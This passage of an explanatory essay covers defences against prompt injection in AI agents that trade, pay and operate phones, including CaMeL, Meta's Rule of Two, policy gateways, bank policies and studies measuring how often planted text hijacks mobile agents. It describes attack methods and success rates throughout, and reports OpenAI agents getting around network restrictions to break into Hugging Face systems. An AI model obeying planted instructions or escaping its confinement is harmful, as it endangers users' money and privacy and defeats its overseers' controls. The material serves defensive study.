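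Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found the same problem with payments. They built an agent that tracks provenance and tested it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data agents read as they work. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The agent could make that payment because its designers let it "endorse" some untrusted data, meaning that the program could declare in advance that it would trust a particular value. Without endorsement the attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks that needed information from a file.

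Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of provenance tracking, and I think they are right. The record accurately shows that the ticker came from the article, but not whether the article is honest or whether its author owns the stock.

A more open-ended request can defeat even the protection that the plan provides. Another AgentDojo task has the agent read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for each available tool and used the file's contents to select which one to run. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the program did what the user had asked, which was to follow the file.

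The agent could narrow the risk without refusing the request by showing the customer the ticker and its source and waiting for approval, or by buying only from a list of large, heavily traded companies that the customer chose beforehand. With such a list, the article's author could influence which of these companies she bought but could not steer her money into his own tiny company. However, an agent that searches the news for little-known companies cannot do its job from a list of well-known ones. Several of the instructions Robinhood suggests have the same difficulty.

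### What the protection costs

Critics of this approach say it makes agents less useful, and its supporters largely agree, though the two sides dispute how much usefulness is lost. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper whose 11 authors, from organizations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, recommend designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

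How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on its policies. Tallam and Miller cite an early result in which it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Garby and colleagues reran it three times on each of the benchmark's 16 banking tasks. With the policies off, it solved 67% or 71%, depending on the model. With them on, it solved 37.5% with either model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL on the full benchmark, but that CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

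Both comparisons come from people promoting a competing design, and SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup. Garby and colleagues' banking sample is small, with wide margins of error. Still, Garby and colleagues note the same pattern in another group's system, which completed 15 of 21 workplace messaging tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

The banking results weaken this objection somewhat. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attacker can't send money when the user has asked for a summary of recent transactions. Splitting the work between two models stops most of these attacks without any policy, which avoids most of the lost tasks. The losses come mainly from protecting tasks that already involve a dangerous action. Stock trading consists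 mostly of such tasks, so a broker would lose more of them than these averages suggest.

Garby and colleagues' agent kept its checks on and still solved 75% of the banking tasks with its best-performing models, roughly the same as CaMeL without policies. Endorsement accounts for part of that result. The agent decides what to trust before it sees any untrusted text, so an attacker cannot persuade it to make an exception. However, the system does not prevent the planner from making too many exceptions itself.

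### The Rule of Two

Developers can get some of the benefit without rebuilding their agents around CaMeL. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for deciding when an agent may work alone. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

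An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, can see the whole inbox and can send mail. An instruction planted in a spam message could make the assistant forward private emails to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, blocking its access to private data, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new.

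A trading agent that follows the news has all three properties. It reads articles by strangers, has access to a brokerage account and places orders. Under Meta's rule, it should not trade overnight without approval or an equally reliable check. A Robinhood customer allows unapproved trading when she runs a Loop with approvals off. An agent that rebalances using only the broker's data has two of the properties and could run unattended. Gemini has all three when it shops in an app that shows sellers' descriptions, which supports Google's decision to hand the final step back to the user.

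The rule is useful because a developer can apply it before writing any code, but it does not account for the size of the possible loss. A hijacked purchase of a $5 sandwich and a hijacked sale of a retirement portfolio count as the same combination of properties. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule fits background work poorly because a human check would interrupt it.

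### Policy gateways

A policy gateway is software that sits between an agent and a service and checks each tool call. In PolicyLayer's example for Robinhood, the customer caps every trade at $500, allows only two index funds and Apple shares, blocks options and cryptocurrency, and has larger orders sent to her for approval. If a planted instruction leads the agent to order $40,000 of an unknown stock, the gateway stops the order before it reaches the broker.

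PolicyLayer sells this service, and its criticism of Robinhood dates from June, before Robinhood introduced Trade Approvals. Its design is still sound, and simpler than CaMeL. The gateway checks the order itself, so it doesn't need a record of where the ticker came from. It would block an order for the tiny company in the rebalancing note, or for a similar one the agent picked by mistake. Other trading agents need such limits too, since an audit discussed later, under account limits, found that they lacked them.

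The rules have to work together, though. A cap on each trade needs to be paired with a daily limit, as it is at Coinbase. A list of allowed symbols keeps the agent out of obscure stocks but does not stop it from selling the user's index funds at a bad moment. The gateway would also approve a purchase of Apple shares prompted by a false story about Apple if it was under the cap.

A gateway also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The position paper calls this complete mediation, meaning that every request has to pass the check. An agent with its own direct connection to the broker can place orders without passing through the gateway. The gateway company becomes another party that handles the customer's orders and has to secure its own systems. Limits on the broker's servers avoid both problems because every order has to reach the broker. They would also cover Robinhood's in-app agent,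 which has no outside connection for a customer to route through a gateway.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which symbols, recipients and amounts are acceptable, and keep the rules up to date. Willison points out that the CaMeL paper itself acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain its security policies. Asking ordinary users to think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous", because he finds it hard himself after two decades of work on application security. Tallam and Miller expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

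One response is to have a model write the rules from the user's request. The position paper warns against trusting those rules without checking them. Software can perfectly enforce a rule that is wrong, and an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context that is hard to express in code. Nikolaou and colleagues let the model propose only a fixed set of requirement types, and their software rejects any requirement that does not match a real tool. This prevents some errors but doesn't establish that the rule matches what the user meant.

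Tallam and Miller would instead sort actions by risk. Reading public or open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files would need a light confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and irreversible actions would need strong approval. This could remove many interruptions on a phone, because browsing a menu is harmless and filling a basket is easy to undo. It would help much less with trading, where nearly every order falls into the strictest group.

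I think the objection about labor is weaker for brokers than it first appears. Every basic stock order has the same few parts, chiefly the stock, whether to buy or sell, and the amount, so a broker can write sensible default limits once and let customers tighten them. Phones allow many more kinds of action, and a rule for one app may make no sense in another.

### Gaps between protected parts

The guarantees cover only the information flows that the system checks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak a secret when a program skips a step. For example, a program might change a public value only when the account balance is above some figure. If the value is unchanged, anyone who can see it can infer that the balance is lower, but CaMeL does not tag the value as secret because the step never ran. Closing such leaks takes careful design, so Garby and colleagues wrote machine-checked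 proofs for their own system.

A larger gap opens when agents give work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the entire request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

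The same thing could happen to a customer who tries to satisfy the Rule of Two by having one agent research stocks and another place the orders. If the trading agent receives the research report as part of its instructions, separating the two achieves little. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix the problem by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the provenance attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The gap is real, but the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited it. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

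A harder objection is that capable agents will find holes in whatever confines them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on internal tests used a shared software service to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The position paper attributes the escape to incomplete enforcement, since the shared service could make internet requests that the agents could not make directly. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard complete mediation is to achieve in a large system. A broker has an easier job because it can check orders at the single point where they enter the market.

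### Screens

The methods described so far work best when an agent calls named tools. A policy can check the recipient of a payment, but it can't easily tell whether a tap at a certain point on the screen will add a topping, place an order or open an advertisement. An agent that uses a screen also normally looks at it before every action, which CaMeL's privileged model must not do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial solution for desktop computers. Without seeing the screen, a privileged model writes the entire plan, including what to do if a login page appears, a button is missing or a cookie notice covers the page. A quarantined model then looks at the screen and identifies which of these situations applies. The plans average 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

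The researchers say their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of the 109 tasks behind it, the design solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. A user whose agent is ordering dinner needs the first attempt to work, so the lower number matters more to her. The result does show that an agent can complete some tasks on a screen its planner cannot see, and the researchers expect better planning models to improve the results.

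Their design stops planted text from adding new actions to the plan, but an attacker can still make the agent choose a bad branch of it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack but not others. A second model asked to confirm the click did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones, and subtle changes to an advertisement's pixels also got past it.

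Steering an agent through a whole payment this way would be harder, because the attacker would have to predict a more specific plan and mislead the agent several times. The researchers did not test phones, but phone apps also mix advertisements, sellers' text and the app's own buttons on one screen. App functions avoid much of this difficulty because a function called "place order" can have separate fields for the item and the price, which a policy can check directly. Until Google lets other companies' agents call app functions, though, those agents will have to rely mostly on the screen.

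## The case for blocking outside agents

Limits built into a bank's interface for agents do not restrict an agent that instead logs in to the ordinary website with the customer's password. In October 2026 several of the largest American banks and brokers said they were refusing such agents. They argue that a bank cannot judge whether somebody has hijacked an outside agent, because it does not know which model the agent runs on, what the customer told it or what it has read since. The bank sees only the agent's requests, and if one of them sends money to a stranger, the bank may be unable to get the money back.

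The question became pressing in September, when Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, Muse can browse, fill out forms, negotiate and make purchases for its user. An assistant like that is more useful if it can also pay bills, but many people's banks offer it no official way to do so.

### What the banks and brokers decided

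On JPMorgan Chase's third-quarter earnings call on October 13, an analyst asked chief executive Jamie Dimon about the risk from agents. Dimon warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents" and said the bank was building tools to protect its customers, according to ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). He also said JPMorgan was "not against agents or for agents", and the bank uses them internally. A spokeswoman told CNBC that JPMorgan does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them, because it is unsafe.

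Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, made a similar argument on his company's call that week. "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients," he told analysts, as Pan reported for The Epoch Times. Wurster objected to outside agents operating inside Schwab's systems without Schwab's controls. He later told Bloomberg that neither Schwab nor the client could control an agent such as Muse once it had the client's password.

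Other institutions chose different rules. The table draws on National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

| Institution | Policy on outside agents in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in as the customer; lets them read some data through approved connectors |
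| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents that log in as the customer; is building its own connection for agents |
| Citigroup | Does not let agents log in or make transactions; allows limited reading through approved providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents from its platforms |
| Bank of America | Restricts agents; is working with AI companies so that a person authorizes any money leaving an account |
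| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk from November 24, and may limit or end their access at any time |

Morgan Stanley told Axios, a news outlet, that it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms, so its block looks like a precaution. Axios also reported that agents at some banks had appeared to exceed their customers' instructions, though no customer is confirmed to have lost money. Refusing a new kind of access before anyone has been hurt is reasonable for a bank, which would have to deal with frightened customers if something went wrong. But the banks are basing their case more on what agents could do than on known losses.

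### Why a shared password is the worst way in

Suppose a customer wants an agent to warn her when her checking account falls below $500. She gives it her username and password. The agent types them into the bank's login page, the bank texts a code to her phone, and she passes the code on. The bank's server then opens a session and treats every request in it as hers.

The bank therefore cannot easily tell the customer from the agent. A login check establishes that the user has the password and the one-time code, and the agent has both. The code was meant to stop someone with only the password, but it offers no protection here because the customer helped the agent past it. Afterwards, the bank's records may not show which clicks were hers. A broker that receives an order over MCP at least knows that it came through an agent's connection, even if it can't tell who prompted the order.

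The bank also can't restrict what the agent may do. The agent only needs her balance, but her password gives it access to everything she can reach on the website, which may include transfers, new payees and her contact details. If a planted instruction hijacks the agent, the attacker gets the same access. The bank could limit transfers for everybody who uses the website, but that would limit her too.

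Shutting the agent out is no easier, because she has to change the password, which also shuts out any budgeting program or adviser's software that relies on it. Until she does, the agent's developer may hold a working copy, and an attacker who breaks into the developer's systems could take many customers' passwords at once. Amazon gave a similar reason for blocking Muse from its marketplace in September. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* reports that Amazon said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

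Banks dealt with this problem before there were AI agents. Budgeting programs collected customers' passwords and copied figures from the bank's web pages, a practice called screen scraping. The usual replacement is a token, a separate credential that the bank issues to one outside company for a stated purpose. In 2020, Charles Schwab announced token access for several financial software companies. Clients could choose which accounts each company could read and change that access at any time, and Schwab kept a record of their consent. With such a token, the customer in the example could let the agent read one balance. A hijacked agent could still leak the balance, but it couldn't use the token to transfer money, and she could cancel the token without changing her password.

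A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' logins. National Law Review calls an agent with a customer's password "indistinguishable from the customer" to the bank's systems. That is true of the credentials, but a bank can look for other clues, such as a connection from a data center instead of a home, or a form filled in faster than a person could type.

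These clues are only probabilistic. Schwab blocks major agents ten to twenty times a week, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, and Wurster takes the low number to mean that people are not yet ready to trust AI with their accounts. He may be right, but the number includes only the attempts that Schwab recognized. An agent operating the broker's app on the client's own phone would probably leave fewer clues than one logging in from a distant server. Meta says it is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent signal to a company that it is acting for a customer. That would help banks identify agents whose developers want them recognized, but banks would still need to detect the rest.

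### Schwab's middle course

Schwab is willing to let AI into its accounts but wants to decide how it connects. In October the company planned to let outside models connect through its own MCP server. They would be able to retrieve balances and investment research but not move money. MCP does not impose this restriction, but Schwab can make the connection read-only by leaving out every tool that changes anything.

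Schwab had expanded its plan by the time it launched the server. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (2026), a press release of November 12, describes a pilot for selected clients who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their agents can read account data, analyze the performance of the clients' holdings and create alerts. If the account is enabled for thinkorswim, Schwab's platform for active traders, the agent can also prepare, place and manage trades, with the client "in-the-loop". The release does not list money transfers among the agents' abilities.

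So the distinction is now between actions that leave the client's assets at Schwab and actions that could send them elsewhere, rather than between reading and acting. Robinhood made roughly the same distinction in May. Schwab has not described a dedicated account like Robinhood's, so protection against a bad trade depends more on the client confirming trades. As with Robinhood's Trade Approvals, it is unclear from the announcement whether the company's servers or the agent itself would ask for that confirmation.

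The pilot weakens the claim that banks and brokers simply refuse outside AI. It also supports the stronger part of their argument. Schwab could allow trading through one AI company for a small group of clients, watch what happened, and withdraw it if necessary, but it has no comparable way to introduce password logins gradually.

### Signal and the text on the screen

Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit foundation, objects to agents for a different reason. It uses end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so even Signal's servers cannot read it. But the app has to decrypt the message so that the operating system can display it to the recipient. An agent with the operating system's permission to read the screen can then read the message without breaking the encryption.

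Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, warned that AI agents are an "existential threat" to secure messaging and to anyone who builds apps for phones or computers (Nolan, 2025). In January she told Bloomberg (2026) that building agents into devices breaks a "blood-brain barrier" between the app and the operating system. An agent that works across apps collects data from many of them in its context window, the text the model processes as it works. An attacker who hijacks the agent could then obtain private messages without attacking Signal.

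Whittaker described agents with root access, meaning unrestricted control of the operating system. Gemini's screen automation, as Google describes it, is more limited. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that campaigns on the same issue, goes further and claims that most agents are designed to read and save everything on the user's screen, which doesn't match Gemini's published design. But an agent with permission to see the screen can read an open conversation without root access. Phone makers are still expanding the set of apps agents can enter.

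Politico reported in November that Signal had begun to block screenshots by default. According to *Telefonul mobil ar putea dezvălui totul despre tine*, an account of that report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, Signal did so to stop agents from reading users' screens. The block should work against an agent that relies on ordinary screenshots, but it may not stop one that reads the accessibility tree. Signal can't simply empty that tree, because blind users need it to hear their messages read aloud.

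An app can only ask the operating system to block screenshots, and it depends on the operating system to enforce the block. If the same company makes the operating system and the agent, the app is relying on that company to restrain its own product. Signal therefore wants operating systems to provide an opt-out that lets users and apps deny AI agents access to their data. Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment to Politico on Signal's accusations.

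User permissions don't fully address Signal's concern, because one person in a conversation can let an agent in without the other's consent. Adevărul gives the example of somebody who sends a friend messages or vacation photos without knowing that the friend has given an agent access to their chats. Ireland's data protection regulator, which oversees Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, is looking into how agents collect and reuse information about people in the sender's position. An opt-out set by the app would protect both people, but it would also overrule a recipient who wanted an agent's help. Some recipients may need that help because they find the phone hard to use.

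### Apps and shops that turn agents away

Companies other than Signal could also use an opt-out, and some already refuse agents by other means. In China, ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, offers a phone assistant called Doubao that operates other companies' apps for the user. Apps including WeChat began restricting it in December 2025. WeChat has as good a security reason as any app, since people use it for both private messages and payments. But its owner, Tencent, competes with ByteDance, and users could end up dealing with Doubao rather than directly with WeChat. A user who chose the phone for its assistant could give it every permission and still be unable to have it operate the app she uses most.

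Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon was suing Perplexity, an AI company whose agent can shop for its users, claiming that the agent had introduced privacy vulnerabilities. Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents. It has since blocked Muse, in September, and made what National Law Review calls enforcement demands to Perplexity over its Comet browser. The airline Delta and the review site Yelp have also shut agents out.

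Amazon argues that an unauthorized agent breaks the conditions of use that Amazon's customers have accepted. If that is right, an agent needs the site's permission as well as the customer's. The same question divides banks and their customers. The banking source who spoke to Reuters warned against automatically calling an agent's activity unauthorized when the account holder had handed over the login. In such a case, the account holder has authorized the activity but the bank has not.

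A shop has a weaker security case for blocking outside agents than a bank does. An unwanted order for batteries can usually be canceled or returned, while a transfer to a criminal often can't be recovered. A shop also earns money from what people see while they browse, including advertisements that an agent has no reason to look at, so it has more to lose than a bank does from agents that work correctly.

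### What else the blocks protect

Critics can point to similar motives at the banks. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which assistants would automatically keep moving households' cash to wherever it earned most. The average checking account pays about 0.1%, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with at least $330. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. Schwab is exposed too. It earns much of its interest income by investing clients' idle cash at higher rates than it pays them, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter*.

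Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called fears of such an exodus "completely overdone", because customers can already go online and move their money quickly. His bank is also the one that chose not to block agents outright. This is consistent with the other banks blocking agents because they fear losing deposits, but it is a single case, and Wells Fargo had protected itself in another way by making customers bear the risk of using an agent.

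The banks are building rivals to the products they exclude. JPMorgan has begun a pilot of Smart Cash, which forecasts a user's cash flow and moves funds to maximize yield, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Sløk warned about outside agents that would do the same. Schwab's own assistant, Charley, can add beneficiaries and update contact information, according to Charles Schwab's *Meet Charley, Schwab's New AI-Powered Assistant* (2026). A thief would also want to make these changes. A bank can defend allowing only its own assistant by saying that it chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided what the assistant may read. This is a fair defense as long as the assistant reads mostly the bank's own material, but it would be less convincing if the assistant also read the customer's email.

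Customers also have some claim to their own data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer authorizes. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a court blocked enforcement, and the April 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without effect. In August the bureau sent a revised proposal for review within the government. The bureau still has to decide whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorized representative. Even a strong version of the rule would help agents more with reading accounts than with acting on them, because a right to see account data does not include a right to have software spend the money.

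Supporters of open access add that bans push people toward riskier methods. Somebody who wants an agent to pay her JPMorgan bills has no official way to arrange it, and the bank has set no date for one. She can give up, or give her password to a less scrupulous agent that is better at passing for a person. An earlier dispute suggests that not everybody would hand over a password. In 2025 Schwab and Fidelity made customers reset passwords they had shared with software that financial advisers use to see their clients' retirement accounts. The chief executive of Pontera, which makes such software, called Fidelity's action an "anticompetitive power grab". But an adviser quoted in The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms* said advisers could instead share a screen with the client, which is slower and leaves the client operating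 the account. People who turn to an agent because they don't want to operate the account themselves may be less patient.

Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software firm Embat, proposes giving agents a digital version of the mandates banks already use for companies, instead of a password. A mandate lets an employee operate a business's account within defined limits, with a second person's approval and a record of who authorized what. The banks' stated security concerns don't rule this out, and Schwab's pilot is a step toward it.

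### Telling security from competition

A bank can have both motives, and most of what banks have done so far fits either. JPMorgan's dispute with Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other firms' apps, is typical. The bank moved to charge for access to customers' data, and the dispute ended in 2025 when Plaid agreed to pay. Charging for a request does not make it safer, which points to a commercial motive. But PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan found that only 13% of data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions, so the bank could argue that it was recovering the cost of handling the rest.

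Schwab's November pilot is just as ambiguous. A company worried about theft would let agents trade before letting them transfer money out, but so would one worried about losing deposits, because trades keep the client's assets at Schwab, and trading brought it $1.1 billion in revenue in the third quarter.

Signal's motives are easier to judge. It is a nonprofit with no low-yield deposits to protect and no shopping agent to promote, and an agent would expose its messages equally no matter who built it. Its argument therefore deserves more weight, although it concerns privacy and doesn't show that banks need to forbid payments.

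The banks' case for blocking outside agents would be easier to judge if they published figures on fraud and mistaken payments separately for password logins, read-only tokens and official connections like Schwab's. High losses through passwords and low losses through official connections would support blocking password logins and expanding official connections. A bank that had such figures and still kept its official connection limited would need a reason other than fraud or mistaken payments.

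A more direct test is whether a bank allows a transfer that is safe for the customer but costs the bank deposits. Suppose a customer's bank has already verified a savings account she holds in her own name at another bank, and she asks an outside agent to move $2,000 there for the higher interest. The agent connects officially, the bank caps the amount, and she confirms the transfer in the bank's own app. An attacker would gain little by hijacking that agent, since the money can go only to her. A bank concerned mainly with security should eventually allow the transfer, so continued refusal would suggest that it is mainly protecting its deposits.

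## Whether text on a phone screen can hijack an agent

Signal and the banks that refuse outside agents fear what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often planted text takes over agents that operate phones. Every agent they tested followed such text at least some of the time. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 15% to 86%, but the researchers gave attackers different powers and counted different outcomes as success, so rates from different studies can't be used to rank agents.

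Deivasigamani and colleagues hid instructions in nine places on real phones. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly used content that a stranger could write, such as an email or a product review. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly reworded the planted text until the agent followed it. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumed that the victim had installed a malicious app. Several of the tests used open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In the table, a framework is the software that runs the agent's loop around a model.

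| Study | What the attacker controls | Agents tested | Size of the test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deivasigamani and colleagues | Text in one of nine places | Two open-source frameworks, each with two open-weight models | 420 trials | In most tests, the agent looks up the phone's build number and reports it | 15% to 82% |
| Chen and colleagues | Messages, web pages, posts, stored files or tool replies | Six models | 142 tasks, one run each | The agent takes a step toward the attacker's goal | 40% to 67% of runs that reached the text |
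| Guo and colleagues | A review, comment or similar text in a screenshot | Five models | 1,111 altered screenshots | The agent's next action is the one the attacker wanted | 23% to 30% |
| Jin and colleagues | Text in an app, or a fake dialog box | Three agents | 83 cases | The attacker's goal is met, or the agent accepts the fake dialog, within 15 attempts | 85% to 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | An app on the victim's phone | Five open-source frameworks | Seven attacks | Depends on the attack | Each framework fell to at least six |

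### Nine places to hide an instruction

In one of the nine tests, the instruction was only in the accessibility tree, where the user could not see it. The user asked the agent to summarize what an app showed, and the framework passed the tree's contents, including the hidden instruction, to the model. The model could ignore the instruction, report it as part of the app's content, or follow it by leaving the app, finding the build number in the phone's settings and putting it in its answer. Only the last outcome counted as a successful attack.

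In the MobileRun framework, the hidden line worked in 19 of 20 trials with Google's Gemma 4 and 13 of 20 with Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The table lists the success rates for all nine places.

| Where the instruction was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
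| Window from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden part of the accessibility tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions of a web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event description | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Grocery list | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Notes on a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Saved guide to an app | 100% | 100% | No such feature | No such feature |

In MobileRun, planted text generally worked better inside material the agent had to read than in a window that appeared over an app. The saved guides were the weakest point, and text planted there worked in all 20 trials. To plant it, though, an attacker would first have to alter a file stored with the agent, which is harder than sending someone a calendar invitation.

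The published averages make Mobile-Use look somewhat better than it should, because it has no saved guides and so the most successful attack doesn't apply to it. Over the eight places that both frameworks share, attacks on MobileRun succeed on average 80% of the time with Gemma and 49% with Qwen, compared with 75% and 15% for Mobile-Use. The choice of framework therefore made little difference with Gemma but a large difference with Qwen.

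The 15% comes from 6 successes in 40 trials, all 6 with the hidden line or the web page. But each combination of place, model and setup got only five trials. An agent that obeyed a planted instruction 45% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of not obeying it in any of five trials. The zeros in the last column are encouraging, but they can't show that those places are safe. In the calendar test, the agent in that column began to act on the instruction in two of its five trials but didn't finish, and its score of zero doesn't count these partial hijacks.

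Giving the agent screenshots as well as the tree did not reliably help. With Gemma, MobileRun's success rate rose from 85% to 90% in its direct mode but fell from 89% to 62% when the agent planned first. With Qwen, it fell in both modes, by 7 to 12 percentage points. An agent with both sources could in principle notice that a line in the tree is missing from the screenshot. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest having software make that comparison, but they did not test it.

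Looking up a build number is a safe goal for an experiment because it harms nobody, but the results may not carry over to theft. A model might refuse to send money to a stranger even if it would look up a build number. On the other hand, the detour into the phone's settings is conspicuous and takes several steps, whereas a real attacker might need only one extra tap in an app that is already open. The researchers also warn that leftovers from earlier trials, such as a settings page left open, may have made some attacks easier.

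### Ordinary messages, posts and reviews

An attacker must already control an app on the phone to edit the accessibility tree, but far more people can send an email. Chen and colleagues set up Android emulators, software imitations of phones, with 13 apps for tasks such as mail, messaging and shopping. They planted instructions in content that an agent would encounter while working. After each run, software checked the state of the phone, for example whether an email had gone to an address the attacker controlled. A language model judged the unclear runs, and it agreed with a human expert on 70 of the 76 that both reviewed.

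Gemini 3 Pro took a step toward the attacker's goal in 66.9% of the runs in which it reached the planted text. Three other general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 47.5% to 51.6% of such runs. Two models built to operate screens had rates of 44.3% and 40.4%. These rates include unfinished attacks. The rates for finished attacks alone are 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from autumn 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

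Messages addressed to the user worked well against all the general-purpose models. The researchers suggest this is because emails and text messages carry an implied authority that agents seldom question. Web pages and stored records, such as files and calendar entries, worked especially well against Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions in replies from outside tools worked least well against all six models.

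Tasks that used tools were also less affected by attacks than tasks that used only the screen. Under attack, the number of screen-only tasks that Qwen3.5 completed fell from 59 to 35, while the number of tasks it completed with MCP tools fell from 15 to 14. The support this gives for replacing screens with named functions is modest because the tasks and planted texts differed between the two groups, there were only 22 tool tasks, and each task ran once.

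Most of the models were easy to steer into disrupting the user's work, writing false content or disclosing sensitive information. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model on which attacks aimed at financial loss often worked. Chen and colleagues think the disruption and the false content got through because the instructions resembled ordinary work. A request to attach one more file to an email, for example, looks like something the user might have asked for. These results support Signal's worry about private messages more than the fear of agents emptying bank accounts, though the test had no banking apps.

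Guo and colleagues tested single actions rather than whole tasks. They took 96 screenshots of ten popular apps and used an image-editing model to rewrite a comment, review or similar text to include a lure. They then gave an agent the altered screenshot and a harmless goal, and the agent chose one action. In their example, the user wants to find reviews about a product's battery life, and a planted review nudges the agent to add the product to the cart.

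The lures worked in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases, depending on the model. The app mattered more than the model, with average success rates of 43% on Amazon and 35% on X, but about 20% on TikTok and WhatsApp. Guo and colleagues attribute this difference to how much of the screen shows other users' content. A shopping agent, which has good reason to read reviews, works in the kind of app where they found agents easiest to mislead.

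Success depended most on the attacker's goal. Lures meant to make the agent wait, scroll, give an answer or follow a link succeeded up to 88% of the time. Lures meant to make it tap a different button, follow an account or grant a permission succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Getting the agent to type the attacker's text was among the hardest goals, partly because few of the screens had a text field. Some of the easiest goals are nearly harmless, since making an agent wait only delays it. Following a link is more serious, because the linked page can contain longer instructions.

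The experiment cannot separate hijacks from ordinary mistakes, because the researchers did not run the same agents on the same screens without the lures. An agent that tapped the wrong review by accident would count as hijacked if that was the review the attacker wanted tapped. A single wrong tap is also not in itself a loss. The agent might notice the mistake on the next screen, or it might continue and make matters worse.

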